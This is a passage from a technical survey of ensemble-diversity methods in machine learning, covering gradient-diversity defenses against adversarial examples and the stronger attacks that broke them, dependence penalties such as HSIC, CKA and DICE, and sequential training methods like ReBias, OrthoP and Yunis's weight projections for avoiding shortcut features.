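The similarity penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine between two models' gradients, so it is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal. Yang and colleagues argue that GAL, which favors opposite gradients, makes models contradict each other instead of using different information. They also penalize the gradients' length, because curvature is hard to penalize directly and shorter gradients tend to go with smoother networks. At each training step, they search the inputs close to the training example for the one where the gradients are longest. This search is slow. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds, compared with 139 for GAL.

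They trained versions without each term to see what it contributes, and attacked the ensembles with full knowledge of the weights. The PGD columns give accuracy after 50 steps of projected gradient descent, the repeated procedure described above with a random start. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the ensemble.

| Penalty | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
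|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Cosine, and gradient length at the training points | 30.2 | 0.5 | 30.7 |
| Gradient length at the worst nearby point only | 80.7 | 13.8 | 43.0 |
| Both terms of TRS | 85.1 | 15.1 | 58.1 |

By itself, the cosine penalty gave no protection against PGD. Adding it to the smoothness term raised accuracy under PGD by 4 points on MNIST and 1 point on CIFAR-10, and by 15 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the attacks from different random starts but did not repeat the training, so it is unclear whether the one-point gain would hold in other training runs.

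These figures mix two effects, since smoothness also makes each member harder to fool by itself. A better test of diversity is to create adversarial examples against one member and try them on the others. Yang and colleagues found low transfer for TRS and for DVERGE, which trains each member on examples that exploit the others' brittle features, but GAL's members still shared weaknesses. The low transfer for TRS isn't simply due to its members resisting all attacks, since each one remained vulnerable to attacks on itself.

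Diversity penalties add little robustness to adversarially trained ensembles. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, an adversarially trained ensemble kept 76.1% of its correct answers under PGD attack, and adding the TRS penalty raised this to 76.6%.

### Stronger attacks on diverse ensembles

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training penalty that diversifies the ensemble members' predictions instead of their gradients. The penalty, called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), encourages members to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, without pushing them to disagree about the right one. For example, two members can both be confident that a photograph shows a bird while one ranks "airplane" second and the other ranks "frog" second.

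They reported that the ensemble had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that the ensemble seemed to do better at ε = 0.02 than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model, which was unlikely. They also noticed that the original attacks had taken only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random restarts. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%.

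Two other ensemble defenses did no better. One trained each member on a different two-way grouping of the classes, and its accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Its code combined the members' outputs in a numerically unstable way, which had made the gradients useless to an attacker without making the models robust, a problem called gradient masking. The other mixed networks of different numerical precision, and a simple attack on their averaged probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

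Tramèr and colleagues did not attack GAL, but Yang and colleagues did, with full access to the weights. GAL's accuracy under PGD was 8.3% at ε = 0.01 and 0.6% at ε = 0.02. They say this is much lower than originally claimed because the original attacks had not converged. But Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against attackers who couldn't see the weights, and part of that claim held up. In Yang and colleagues' tests with transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, GAL kept 39.1% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for both ordinary training and ADP, and 65.8% for TRS.

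Gradient masking can also make transfer a misleading test of diversity. A spiky loss surface can lower the cosine similarity between two members' gradients and stop an attacker's small steps from finding adversarial examples that fool both. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes such a surface in a more recent defense, where plotting the loss would have revealed the problem. Low transfer is convincing evidence of diversity only if the attack reliably fools the model it targets and has run until further steps stop helping.

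### Ensemble robustness in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly combine diversity with smoothness or adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains each member on adversarial examples with its own optimizer, arguing that the shared optimizer in ADP, GAL and TRS creates conflicts between members. It reports that attacks transfer less between its members than between those of the earlier methods it tested. *DRIFT* (2025) trains an ensemble of input filters with penalties that separate their gradients and output scores. It reports that attacks on one filter rarely transfer to another at ε = 4/255, for four image architectures. That test used 40 steps of PGD, fewer than the 250 that ADP required, so the result needs a stronger independent check.

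Certification proves that no input change up to a given size can alter a model's answer, so the result doesn't depend on how strong a test attack was. *CEAR* (2026) uses diverse members with smoother decision boundaries and compares two ways of combining their outputs. An optimized geometric median certified more images when the ensemble was confident and the changes were small, while fixed weights with varying noise were more reliable for larger changes.

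*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to hope for more from diversity. If an attack fools members independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially with the number of members. If each member fails 30% of the time, a majority fails 16% of the time with five members and 5% with fifteen. But an attacker who can see the ensemble chooses one input to fool many members at once, so their failures are dependent.

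Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure that kind of shared weakness directly. They estimate how many altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a chosen share of a pool of models, then divide that number by the size of the pool. If the attacker must fool 17 of 20 models, the result is 0.05 when one version fools all 17 and 0.85 when each of the 17 needs its own.

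In pools of digit classifiers, networks that differed only in initialization, as in a random-restart ensemble, shared more weaknesses than networks that also differed in training procedure and architecture. Training 20 varied networks on labels from one teacher network made their weaknesses more alike, so fewer versions were enough, even though attacks on single networks succeeded about as often as before.

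## Penalties on statistical dependence between representations

Gradient penalties and transferred attacks both compare ensemble members through small changes to one image. Another approach is to measure whether the members' representations, the lists of numbers their hidden layers produce, vary together across images. By this measure, a pixel that is black in every photograph can't make two sky detectors look different, because it causes no variation in their representations. Penalizing this dependence also requires no second derivatives.

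Hidden units in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Suppose member A has two hidden units, and their values for four photographs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Member B has learned the same two patterns but stores them in the opposite order, so its values are (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Unit 1 of A has zero correlation with unit 1 of B, and the same holds for unit 2. A penalty on the correlation between same-numbered units would therefore be zero even though the two members hold identical information. Reordering B's units wouldn't solve this, since B could also store a rotated mixture of the two patterns.

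### Comparing pairs of photographs

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which comes from Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, avoids matching units by comparing pairs of examples. For a batch of *n* photographs, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each member, fill an *n* × *n* kernel matrix whose entry for photographs *i* and *j* is the similarity of their representations. With a linear kernel, this is their dot product.
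2. Center each matrix by subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column from every entry, then adding the mean of the whole matrix.
3. Multiply the two centered matrices *K̄* and *L̄* entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by (*n* − 1)².

For member A, the kernel matrix is

```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   1   0   0
 0   0   1  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

Every row and column sums to zero, so centering leaves the matrix unchanged. Member B has the same matrix, so the products of corresponding entries add up to 8, and HSIC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

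HSIC depends on scale, so members could reduce it by shrinking their representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), normalizes it to lie between 0 and 1:

CKA = Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ*L̄*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ² × √Σ *L̄*ᵢⱼ²)

The linear CKA of A and B is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. A member with a single unit that takes the values 1, −1, 0 and 0 has kept only one of A's patterns, and its CKA with A is 4/(√8 × 2) = 0.71. If the unit takes the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, the CKA is 0. When both members have one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

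HSIC with a linear kernel detects only linear dependence. If one member's unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another member's unit is its square, the linear HSIC is zero, although the first unit completely determines the second. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|*u* − *v*|²/2σ²), HSIC over the whole distribution is zero only if the representations are independent, but the bandwidth σ has to be chosen.

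### Cost and batch size

Kernel penalties require little computation. For 256 photographs and 512 units, computing one kernel matrix takes about 34 million multiplications, while processing the same photographs with a ResNet-18 takes about 460 billion.

The batch has to be large, however, because the estimate above is biased upwards. Suppose two members each have 512 units that contain only independent random noise. Their expected linear CKA is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*) for *d* units and *n* photographs, which is 0.97 for a batch of 16 and 0.67 for 256. With so many dimensions, each photograph's representation is similar only to itself, so both kernel matrices are close to the identity matrix.

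An unbiased version of HSIC sets the diagonals of the uncentered kernel matrices to zero and corrects for the means:

[Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + (Σ*K*)(Σ*L*)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2/(*n* − 2) × Σ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

Here Σ*K* and Σ*L* are the sums of all entries, and *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the row sums. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. It gives 0.67 for members A and B, where the biased version gave 0.89, and −1.33 for A and the unit with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, where the biased version gave 0.

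### Why the label has to be held fixed

The outputs of accurate ensemble members must be statistically dependent, since they all predict the same label. Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show birds and two classifiers are always right. Each output equals the label, so either one determines the other, and their mutual information is one bit. Given the label, neither output varies, so their conditional mutual information is zero.

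A penalty on unconditional dependence can therefore succeed only by making a classifier worse. If one of the two classifiers misclassifies 10% of the photographs in each class, they still share 0.53 bits of information, and this falls to zero only when that classifier guesses at random.

The covariance-weighted gradient penalty had the same problem with blueness and shape, and computing the covariance within each class solved it. One could also compute HSIC within each class, but with 100 classes, a batch of 256 contains only two or three images per class, and the unbiased estimate needs at least four.

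### One photograph or two

Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, estimate the conditional dependence with an extra network instead of a kernel. They first tried pushing the members' features apart by ordinary distances, which reduced accuracy, and they blame the symmetries described above. DICE instead uses mutual information, written *I*. If *X* is the image, *Y* the label and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ the features of two members, training minimizes

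−[*I*(*Y*; *Z*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *Z*₂)] + (1/β) × [*I*(*X*; *Z*₁ | *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Y*)] + δ × *I*(*Z*₁; *Z*₂ | *Y*)

The bracket on the left rewards features that predict the label. The β term compresses the features by removing other information about the image, and the δ term penalizes what the two members share beyond the label.

To estimate the shared part, Rame and Cord train a discriminator that receives the class and features from both members. The features come either from one photograph or from two photographs of the same class, and the discriminator outputs the probability *w* that they come from one. If it can tell the two cases apart, the members must share some detail beyond the class, such as something in the background. The members are trained to lower the average of log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) on the one-photograph cases, which is 1.39 when *w* is 0.8 and 0 when the discriminator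 can only guess (*w* = 0.5). The discriminator trains alongside the members, and the same one is used for every pair in the ensemble.

Training was unstable with the redundancy penalty alone. Adding the compression term stabilized it, partly because each member then outputs a mean and a spread for each feature and samples the feature from that distribution.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, ensembles of four separate ResNet-32 networks reached 77.92% accuracy with DICE, 77.51% with ADP (the earlier penalty on predictions) and 77.38% with independent training. Five networks trained with DICE matched seven trained independently. When the members shared their early layers, DICE's gain over independent training was slightly larger, at 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

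Conditioning the redundancy term on the label raised accuracy only slightly with four branches, from 77.30% to 77.51%, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.17 points for the full method. Without the conditioning, members were equally diverse but individually less accurate, as expected from the argument about shared bits. Diversity here is the ratio of errors that only one member of a pair makes to errors that both make. The best penalty strength on validation data was δ = 0.2, and δ = 0.6 made the members too diverse.

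DICE needs no knowledge of any shortcut. But Rame and Cord measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, so their results don't show that the ensemble's members rely on different features when a shortcut is available. They also used other datasets to test whether the ensemble can tell when an image is unfamiliar, and found that using the discriminator's output to lower the ensemble's confidence improved this ability.

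### Independence from a deliberately biased model

Sometimes people know what kind of shortcut to expect but can't mark it in the images, as with texture. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, handle this by building a model *g* that can use little else. For texture, *g* is a convolutional network that sees only small patches of the image. Their method, ReBias, trains the main model *f* to be independent of it:

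minimize over *f*: loss(*f*) + λ × max over *g* of [HSIC(*f*, *g*) − λ_g × loss(*g*)]

Training alternates between updating *g* to learn the task while keeping its dependence on *f* as high as possible, and updating *f* to learn the task while reducing that dependence. The method measures dependence using the unbiased HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, and sets both λ and λ_g to 1.

Bahng and colleagues prove that the outputs of two linear models with Gaussian inputs are independent exactly when the models' weights are orthogonal under the input covariance Σ. If each model has a single output, this means *w*_f · Σ*w*_g = 0, so the weighted squared cosine from the discussion of mixed features is zero.

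For other models, they show that the penalty pushes *f* to separate images that *g* treats as similar. If *g* groups two bird photographs because both contain blue sky, the penalty pushes *f* to represent them differently, even though they have the same label. This conflict arises because the penalty doesn't condition on the label, although Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, whose own method appears below, describe it as conditional.

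The main test, Biased MNIST, gives each digit class its own background color in most training images and assigns colors independently of the digit at test time. The main model uses 7 × 7 filters and *g* uses 1 × 1 filters, which can detect color but not shape. In *RC2020 Report*, Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran the original code and added milder biases. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

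| Training images with the usual color | Ordinary (original) | ReBias (original) | Ordinary (rerun) | ReBias (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 95.0% | | | 96.9 | 96.5 |

ReBias helps only when nearly every training image has the expected color. When 99% or fewer do, ordinary training does at least as well. Chakraborty and Das reran the experiments and write that their results are within 1% of the original ones. But at the 99.7% setting, their ordinary network scored 15 points higher than the original one, which cuts the gain from ReBias from about 31 points to 13. RUBi, a rival method that reweights the loss using the biased model's predictions, reached 90.4% accuracy at the 99.5% setting in the original experiments, well ahead of ReBias,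 but only 65.8% in the rerun.

On nine groups of ImageNet classes, Bahng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to be independent of BagNet-18, a network limited to small patches. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5% on a measure that gives more weight to unusual combinations of texture and class, and from 24.9% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A, photographs that standard networks misclassify. They also trained a video network to be independent of one that can't use motion. Accuracy on ten actions rose from 18.9% to 22.4% in videos of mime artists, which lack the usual scenery.

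Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet result. Their graphics card limited them to batches of 16 instead of 128, and the gradients exploded after one epoch of ReBias training. Accumulating gradients over eight batches didn't help. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches and that accumulation doesn't solve the problem. HSIC is computed from pairs within a batch, and eight batches of 16 contain 960 pairs, compared with 8,128 in one batch of 128. But batch size may not be the whole explanation, since the BagNet trained alone, without HSIC, also failed in their setup, scoring 0% on the texture measure.

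ReBias therefore depends on knowing enough in advance to choose an architecture that can use the shortcut and little else. Chakraborty and Das note that limiting a model to small patches wouldn't isolate a shortcut based on shape or on an object in the background. For the bird photographs, such a model would detect blue sky, but also feathers.

### A small model that absorbs the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, assume that shortcuts are simpler than the intended solution, rather than requiring them to be known in advance. They train a small model and a large one together, then discard the small one. For each class, the ensemble adds the logarithms of the two models' outputs and of the class's overall frequency, then applies softmax to the sums. The loss is the ensemble's cross-entropy plus 0.2 times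 the small model's own cross-entropy. The extra term favors solutions in which the small model captures the simple patterns.

To keep the large model from learning the same patterns, they require the two to be independent given the label. If *x*_h and *x*_l are the features of the large and small models, independence implies

*P*(*y* | *x*_h, *x*_l) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*_h) × *P*(*y* | *x*_l) / *P*(*y*)

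The ensemble multiplies its members' predictions, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' method, which divides one classifier's prediction out of another's. Clark and colleagues force the ensemble to use this formula by fitting a small classifier separately on each model's features, so that each gives the best prediction it can by itself.

When an ensemble combines its members' predictions as if their evidence were independent, the cross-entropy loss penalizes duplicated evidence. Suppose two classes are equally common and each of two models alone gives "bird" a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3:1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9:1 and the correct probability is 0.9. If both models rely on the same patch of sky, the correct probability is still 0.75, and predicting 0.9 raises the average cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.65. The ensemble can lower its loss if one model stops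 using the sky.

Fitting these classifiers requires solving a small logistic regression on every batch and backpropagating through its solution. Clark and colleagues used batches of at least 256 examples with every class well represented. Training took about twice as long for ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long for larger language and vision-language models.

The tests used data where known shortcuts no longer work. In the table, "bias known" means an ensemble that includes a model designed by hand to use only the targeted shortcut.

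| Test | Ordinary | Small and large model | With independence step | Bias known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on colored backgrounds | 67.8 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Digits with a colored corner patch | 58.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| Questions about photographs (VQA-CP) | 57.7 | 59.1 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI Hard) | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

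On the digits and the sentence pairs, most of the gain came from adding the small model, and the independence step added 0.3 to 5 points. It added 9 points on VQA-CP. In the VQA-CP results, the small model was also used at test time to rule out very unlikely answers, such as a color in reply to a "How many" question.

The step slightly reduced accuracy on the animal photographs. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the network's nearly perfect accuracy on its training images, which makes the fitted classifiers degenerate. When the labels are already certain, the formula also no longer penalizes counting the same evidence twice.

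The size of the small model matters a lot. Two models of equal size did badly, often worse than ordinary training, because the model meant to absorb shortcuts also learned complex patterns. Training the small model first and freezing it also failed, sometimes leaving the large model close to chance. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using OOD development sets. They used the same weight on every task, which makes it more plausible that it would work without such data.

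### Decorrelating the outputs

Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, apply the dependence penalty to the members' output scores and need no knowledge of a shortcut. Their aim is reproducibility, meaning that an ensemble retrained on the same data should give nearly the same predictions as the original. They argue that more varied members cover more of the possible solutions, so their average changes less with retraining.

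For members *i* and *j*, the method averages the product of their scores, *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, over the *k* examples in a batch, giving *C*ᵢⱼ = (1/*k*) Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ. It then adds λ times the sum of *C*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs to the training loss. With several classes, it does this separately for each class's score.

On MNIST, they trained each two-member ensemble 20 times and measured how far each run's probabilities were from the average of the runs. The distance fell from 0.078 to about 0.004, while accuracy stayed at 99.2%. For eight-member ensembles without the penalty, the distance was still 0.046. The share of test images on which two runs chose different digits fell less, from 0.64% to 0.35–0.38%.

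On a private dataset for predicting ad clicks, with hundreds of billions of examples, penalizing unconditional dependence made training more reproducible but reduced accuracy. The relative difference between two runs was 11.25% for a single network, 6.5% for an ordinary ensemble of three, and 4.73% with the penalty at λ = 0.5, which raised the cross-entropy by 0.38%. At λ = 5 the difference fell to 2.88%, but the cross-entropy rose by 4.66%.

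Members with ten classes may be able to avoid that conflict without becoming different. Suppose one member always gives the correct class a score of 10 and every other class 0, while another gives the correct class 0 and every other class −10. Their scores differ by 10 for every class, so both members give identical probabilities for every image. Yet one of the two scores for each class is always zero, so their product is zero and the penalty is too. This may partly explain why MNIST accuracy didn't suffer, although a version that subtracts each member's average score, which a constant shift can't satisfy, behaved similarly. The advertising model has only one score per member, so its members can't avoid the conflict this way.

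### Low dependence with identical mistakes

The other measures can also be close to zero for members that make the same mistakes. Suppose two members each have a single feature that records only whether a photograph contains blue sky. If this always matches the label in the training photographs, neither feature varies once the label is known, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Both members still misclassify every sparrow on a pavement. DICE's compression term pushes features toward this case by reducing the information each member retains beyond the label, which limits how much two members can share beyond it.

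CKA can be low even when ensemble members use the same features, because the patterns that vary most may not be the ones the classifier uses. According to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, linear CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or rescaled as a whole, but not under arbitrary linear changes, so stretching one unit can alter it. Suppose two members each have the same sky unit with variance 1 and a private unit with variance 9 that is independent of everything else. Their linear CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01, even if both final layers use only the sky unit and make identical predictions.

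Any method that trains on CKA directly runs this risk. Yunis trains on CKA in the 2026 thesis, and the resulting ensembles beat random-restart ensembles on image probes but not in language modeling.

ReBias is less exposed to this failure because its comparison model can use only a limited set of features. On Biased MNIST at the 99.7% setting, accuracy on the randomly colored test images rose as HSIC fell during training. In the other cases, counting the errors that members share on images where the shortcut fails is a more direct check. Rame and Cord counted shared errors, but on ordinary images, where a pair of sky detectors can be right almost every time, as can a pair with only one sky detector.

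## Training models in sequence, each barred from earlier features

Counting shared mistakes shows whether two members rely on the same shortcut, but only after both have finished training. Training the models one at a time allows more control. Researchers train a model, work out what it relied on, bar later models from using it, and train the next model from scratch, repeating until a new model can no longer do the task. "Find another explanation" does this by forbidding particular pixels in particular photographs. Other versions forbid directions in the input, directions in the weights, or whatever a deliberately simple model has learned.

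### Removing the input directions a model used

Morwani and colleagues base their version on a definition of simplicity bias that doesn't require anyone to name the features. It uses a projection *P*, which keeps the part of an input that lies in some subspace. The rest of the input, at right angles to that subspace, is *P*⊥*x*. If an input has blueness 3 and birdlikeness 2, and *P* keeps only blueness, then *Px* is (3, 0) and *P*⊥*x* is (0, 2). By their definition, a network is biased if some *P* meets three conditions:

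- *P* keeps far fewer dimensions than the input has.
- Combining *Px* from one image with *P*⊥*x* from another gives nearly the same output as the image that supplied *Px*.
- A separate model trained only on *P*⊥*x* is still accurate, so the network ignores useful information.

They prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can learn to use only the simplest feature. In their data, the input coordinates are independent given the label. Coordinate 1 is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. The other coordinates need more complicated boundaries, although at least one of them also separates the classes perfectly. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, then under some technical conditions the network uses only coordinate 1, however many others there are. Its output is (γ*x*₁ + 1)/(4√(1 + γ²)) when *x*₁ ≥ 1/γ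 and (γ*x*₁ − 1)/(4√(1 + γ²)) when *x*₁ ≤ −1/γ. The proof by Shah and colleagues covers one specific dataset of this kind.

To test the idea on photographs, Morwani and colleagues took 2,048 features per image from a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a network with 100 hidden units on top. They computed *P* from the network's first weight matrix. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms σ*uv*ᵀ, where *v* is a pattern in the layer's input, *u* is the pattern of hidden units that responds to it, and the singular value σ is the strength of the response. After training, a few terms dominated, and *P* keeps the patterns *v* with the largest σ.

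The table gives the accuracy after swapping some of each image's features with those of another image chosen at random. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions in *P* | No swap | Everything outside *P* swapped | Only *P* swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
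| Digit and photograph | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |

On two-class Imagenette, one direction out of 2,048 nearly determines the predicted label, and swapping it reduces the network's performance to chance. The 62.5% for Waterbirds is probably also close to chance, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. If three quarters of the photographs show landbirds, two random photographs have the same label 62.5% of the time. Swapping the other directions changed the networks' output scores by 25% to 39%, so they still have some influence.

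When the initial weights are larger, they barely move during training, and no small group of terms comes to dominate. In this case, Morwani and colleagues search directly for a projection *P* such that the network is accurate on *Px* and gives every class equal probability on *P*⊥*x*. This also worked with few directions, between 1 and 15 depending on the dataset, although on ten-class Imagenette accuracy fell about 12 points when the rest of the input was swapped.

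Their training method, OrthoP, trains one network, finds *P*, and trains a second network on *P*⊥*x*. For data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, they prove that the first network depends only on coordinate 1 and the second only on the remaining coordinates.

On the real datasets the separation was much weaker. The two measures, both given as percentages, were "mistake diversity" (the share of the more accurate model's mistakes that the other model avoids) and the correlation between the two models' scores within each class.

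| Dataset | Mistake diversity, restart | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Score correlation, restart | Score correlation, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9 | 21.2 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6 | 11.4 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | 2.9 | 14.5 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.0 | 5.6 | 99.8 | 78.7 |

OrthoP's pairs are clearly more diverse than pairs of restarts, which are almost copies of each other. But on the three photograph datasets, OrthoP's two models still share 79% to 89% of the more accurate model's mistakes, and their scores are more than 90% correlated. The correlation fell furthest on the digit-and-photograph images. The mistake diversity there means little, because the models make so few mistakes that the figure varied by 7.9 points between runs.

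With Gaussian noise added to the pretrained features, averaging the scores of an OrthoP pair gave more accurate predictions than averaging those of a restart pair. But noise disturbs all features at random, so this is only weak evidence of how an OrthoP pair would classify a waterbird on land.

### What a removed direction leaves behind

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a similar loop to remove from the data a property that should not affect later decisions, such as gender. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the property and projects the classifier's weight vector out of the data. The loop ends when no linear classifier can predict the property. The method then keeps the cleaned data and discards the classifiers, whereas OrthoP keeps the classifiers.

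The repetition matters because removing a classifier's weight vector disables that classifier but not necessarily the feature it used. In the earlier camera example, projecting out the blueness detector's weights, (1, −1), leaves a combination of the two readings that still includes blueness. Removing blueness completely would require projecting out (1, 0), the direction in which blueness moves the inputs.

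Copies of a feature cause less trouble. If two pixels always have the same blueness, a linear model trained from zero gives them equal weights, because each training step adds a multiple of an input and every input has equal values at those two pixels. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) then removes both copies. An orthogonality penalty on two ensemble members would instead let each use a different pixel.

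Morwani and colleagues' theorem also holds for rotated data, in which the features change the inputs in perpendicular directions. A single projection fails for the camera because its features change the inputs in directions that aren't perpendicular.

### Removing weight directions from every layer

Yunis extends the loop to many rounds and to deeper networks. After each round, the method decomposes every weight matrix except the last layer's and adds the three strongest input patterns *v* to a growing list for that layer. It then resets the network's weights to their initial state and trains again. If the columns of *V* are the listed patterns, each training step replaces the gradient ∇*W* with

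∇*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

and applies the same projection to the weights. Every row of *W* then stays at right angles to every listed pattern, so the layer can't respond to any of them.

On the digit-and-photograph images, Yunis trained a network with four layers of 256 hidden units for up to 50 rounds, typically of 2,000 epochs each. To find out which half of an image a network used, he replaced one half with its counterpart from the other class and kept the label. A network that relies only on the digit misclassifies every image when the digits are swapped and makes no extra errors when the photographs are swapped.

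The early rounds showed this pattern almost exactly. Over later rounds, the error from swapping digits fell to near the network's ordinary error, and the error from swapping photographs rose above 70%, so the late networks relied mainly on the photographs. The first layer's strongest patterns changed similarly. The top two were digit detectors in round 1. In later rounds the patterns became finer curves, and eventually the photograph half became visible too.

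Training error stayed near zero in every round. According to Yunis's text, error on held-out images rose as the networks came to depend on the harder feature. One figure caption describes this error as falling, but the reason given, that the task grew more complex, would better explain a rise.

Yunis also trained linear probes to distinguish cars from trucks using the combined middle layers of five networks. Accuracy was 65.1% (±0.5) for networks from early rounds and 69.3% (±3.9) for those from late rounds. The 4.2-point difference is about the size of the late figure's error margin, though Yunis calls it a significant improvement. The swap tests are much stronger evidence that the networks had changed features.

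Constraining the first layer may account for most of the effect. Projecting its weights is equivalent to projecting the inputs, because (*WP*⊥)*x* = *W*(*P*⊥*x*). Pixels mean the same thing in every network, so a blocked pixel pattern stays blocked in later networks. Hidden units have no fixed meaning across networks, so a new network can carry the digit's signal through hidden directions that are not on the list. Yunis criticizes OrthoP as a naive projection that lacks the singular-vector basis and is easy to fool in high dimensions, but OrthoP takes its directions from the principal components of the first layer's weights, which are nearly the same as singular vectors. The larger differences are that Yunis runs many rounds, constrains deeper layers and starts from pixels. Repeating the experiment with only the first layer constrained would show how much the deeper layers matter.

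### Why flattening the weights defeats the method

Yunis also tried a version that treats each weight matrix as one long vector and keeps the new gradient at right angles to the earlier directions in that larger space. The networks learned almost nothing about the photographs. He attributes this to orthogonality being easy to satisfy in so many dimensions.

The problem appears in a layer with two inputs, blueness and birdlikeness, and two hidden units. Each row of the layer's weight matrix holds one hidden unit's weights.

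```
Earlier network     Allowed if flattened     Allowed by the projection
   1  0                  0  0                     0  1
   0  0                  1  0                     0  1
```

In the earlier network, hidden unit 1 responds to blueness. In the middle matrix, hidden unit 2 does. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are orthogonal even though both respond to blueness. The projection blocks the input pattern (1, 0) for every hidden unit, so the left column must be zero and the layer has to use birdlikeness.

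In a 256 × 256 matrix, the flattened rule removes one of 65,536 dimensions for each forbidden term *uv*ᵀ, so the network can still respond to the pattern *v* through the 255 dimensions orthogonal to *u*. The projection removes all 256 dimensions for each pattern, which blocks those responses too.

Yunis also compared against Muon, an optimizer that gives weaker directions in the weights relatively larger updates. Muon spreads learning over more directions but doesn't block the strong ones, so it didn't lead the networks to use the photographs either.

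Yunis notes that a network can get around the projection by building a near-copy of a forbidden pattern with its small entries changed. Suppose the forbidden pattern is a vector *v* with four entries of 1 and 252 entries of 0.126. Flipping the sign of the small entries gives a vector nearly orthogonal to *v*, since 4 − 252 × 0.126² is about zero. If the layer's inputs are large only in the four main places, both vectors respond to the same thing. This may be one reason the method gave no clear gain on a larger network trained on ImageNet.

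### Penalties against a simple first model

The iterative methods above remove whatever features the previous model used. If the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, one can instead make the first model too simple to learn anything but the shortcut. ReBias and the mixed-capacity ensembles of Clark and colleagues rely on similar assumptions but train both models together.

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, train the simple model first. They then train the final model with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two. In outline, the final model minimizes

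classification loss + λ × *I*(final model's output; simple model's output | label)

Like DICE, CMID conditions on the label, so its penalty doesn't conflict with accuracy. The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, face photographs (CelebA) and two text datasets (MultiNLI and CivilComments).

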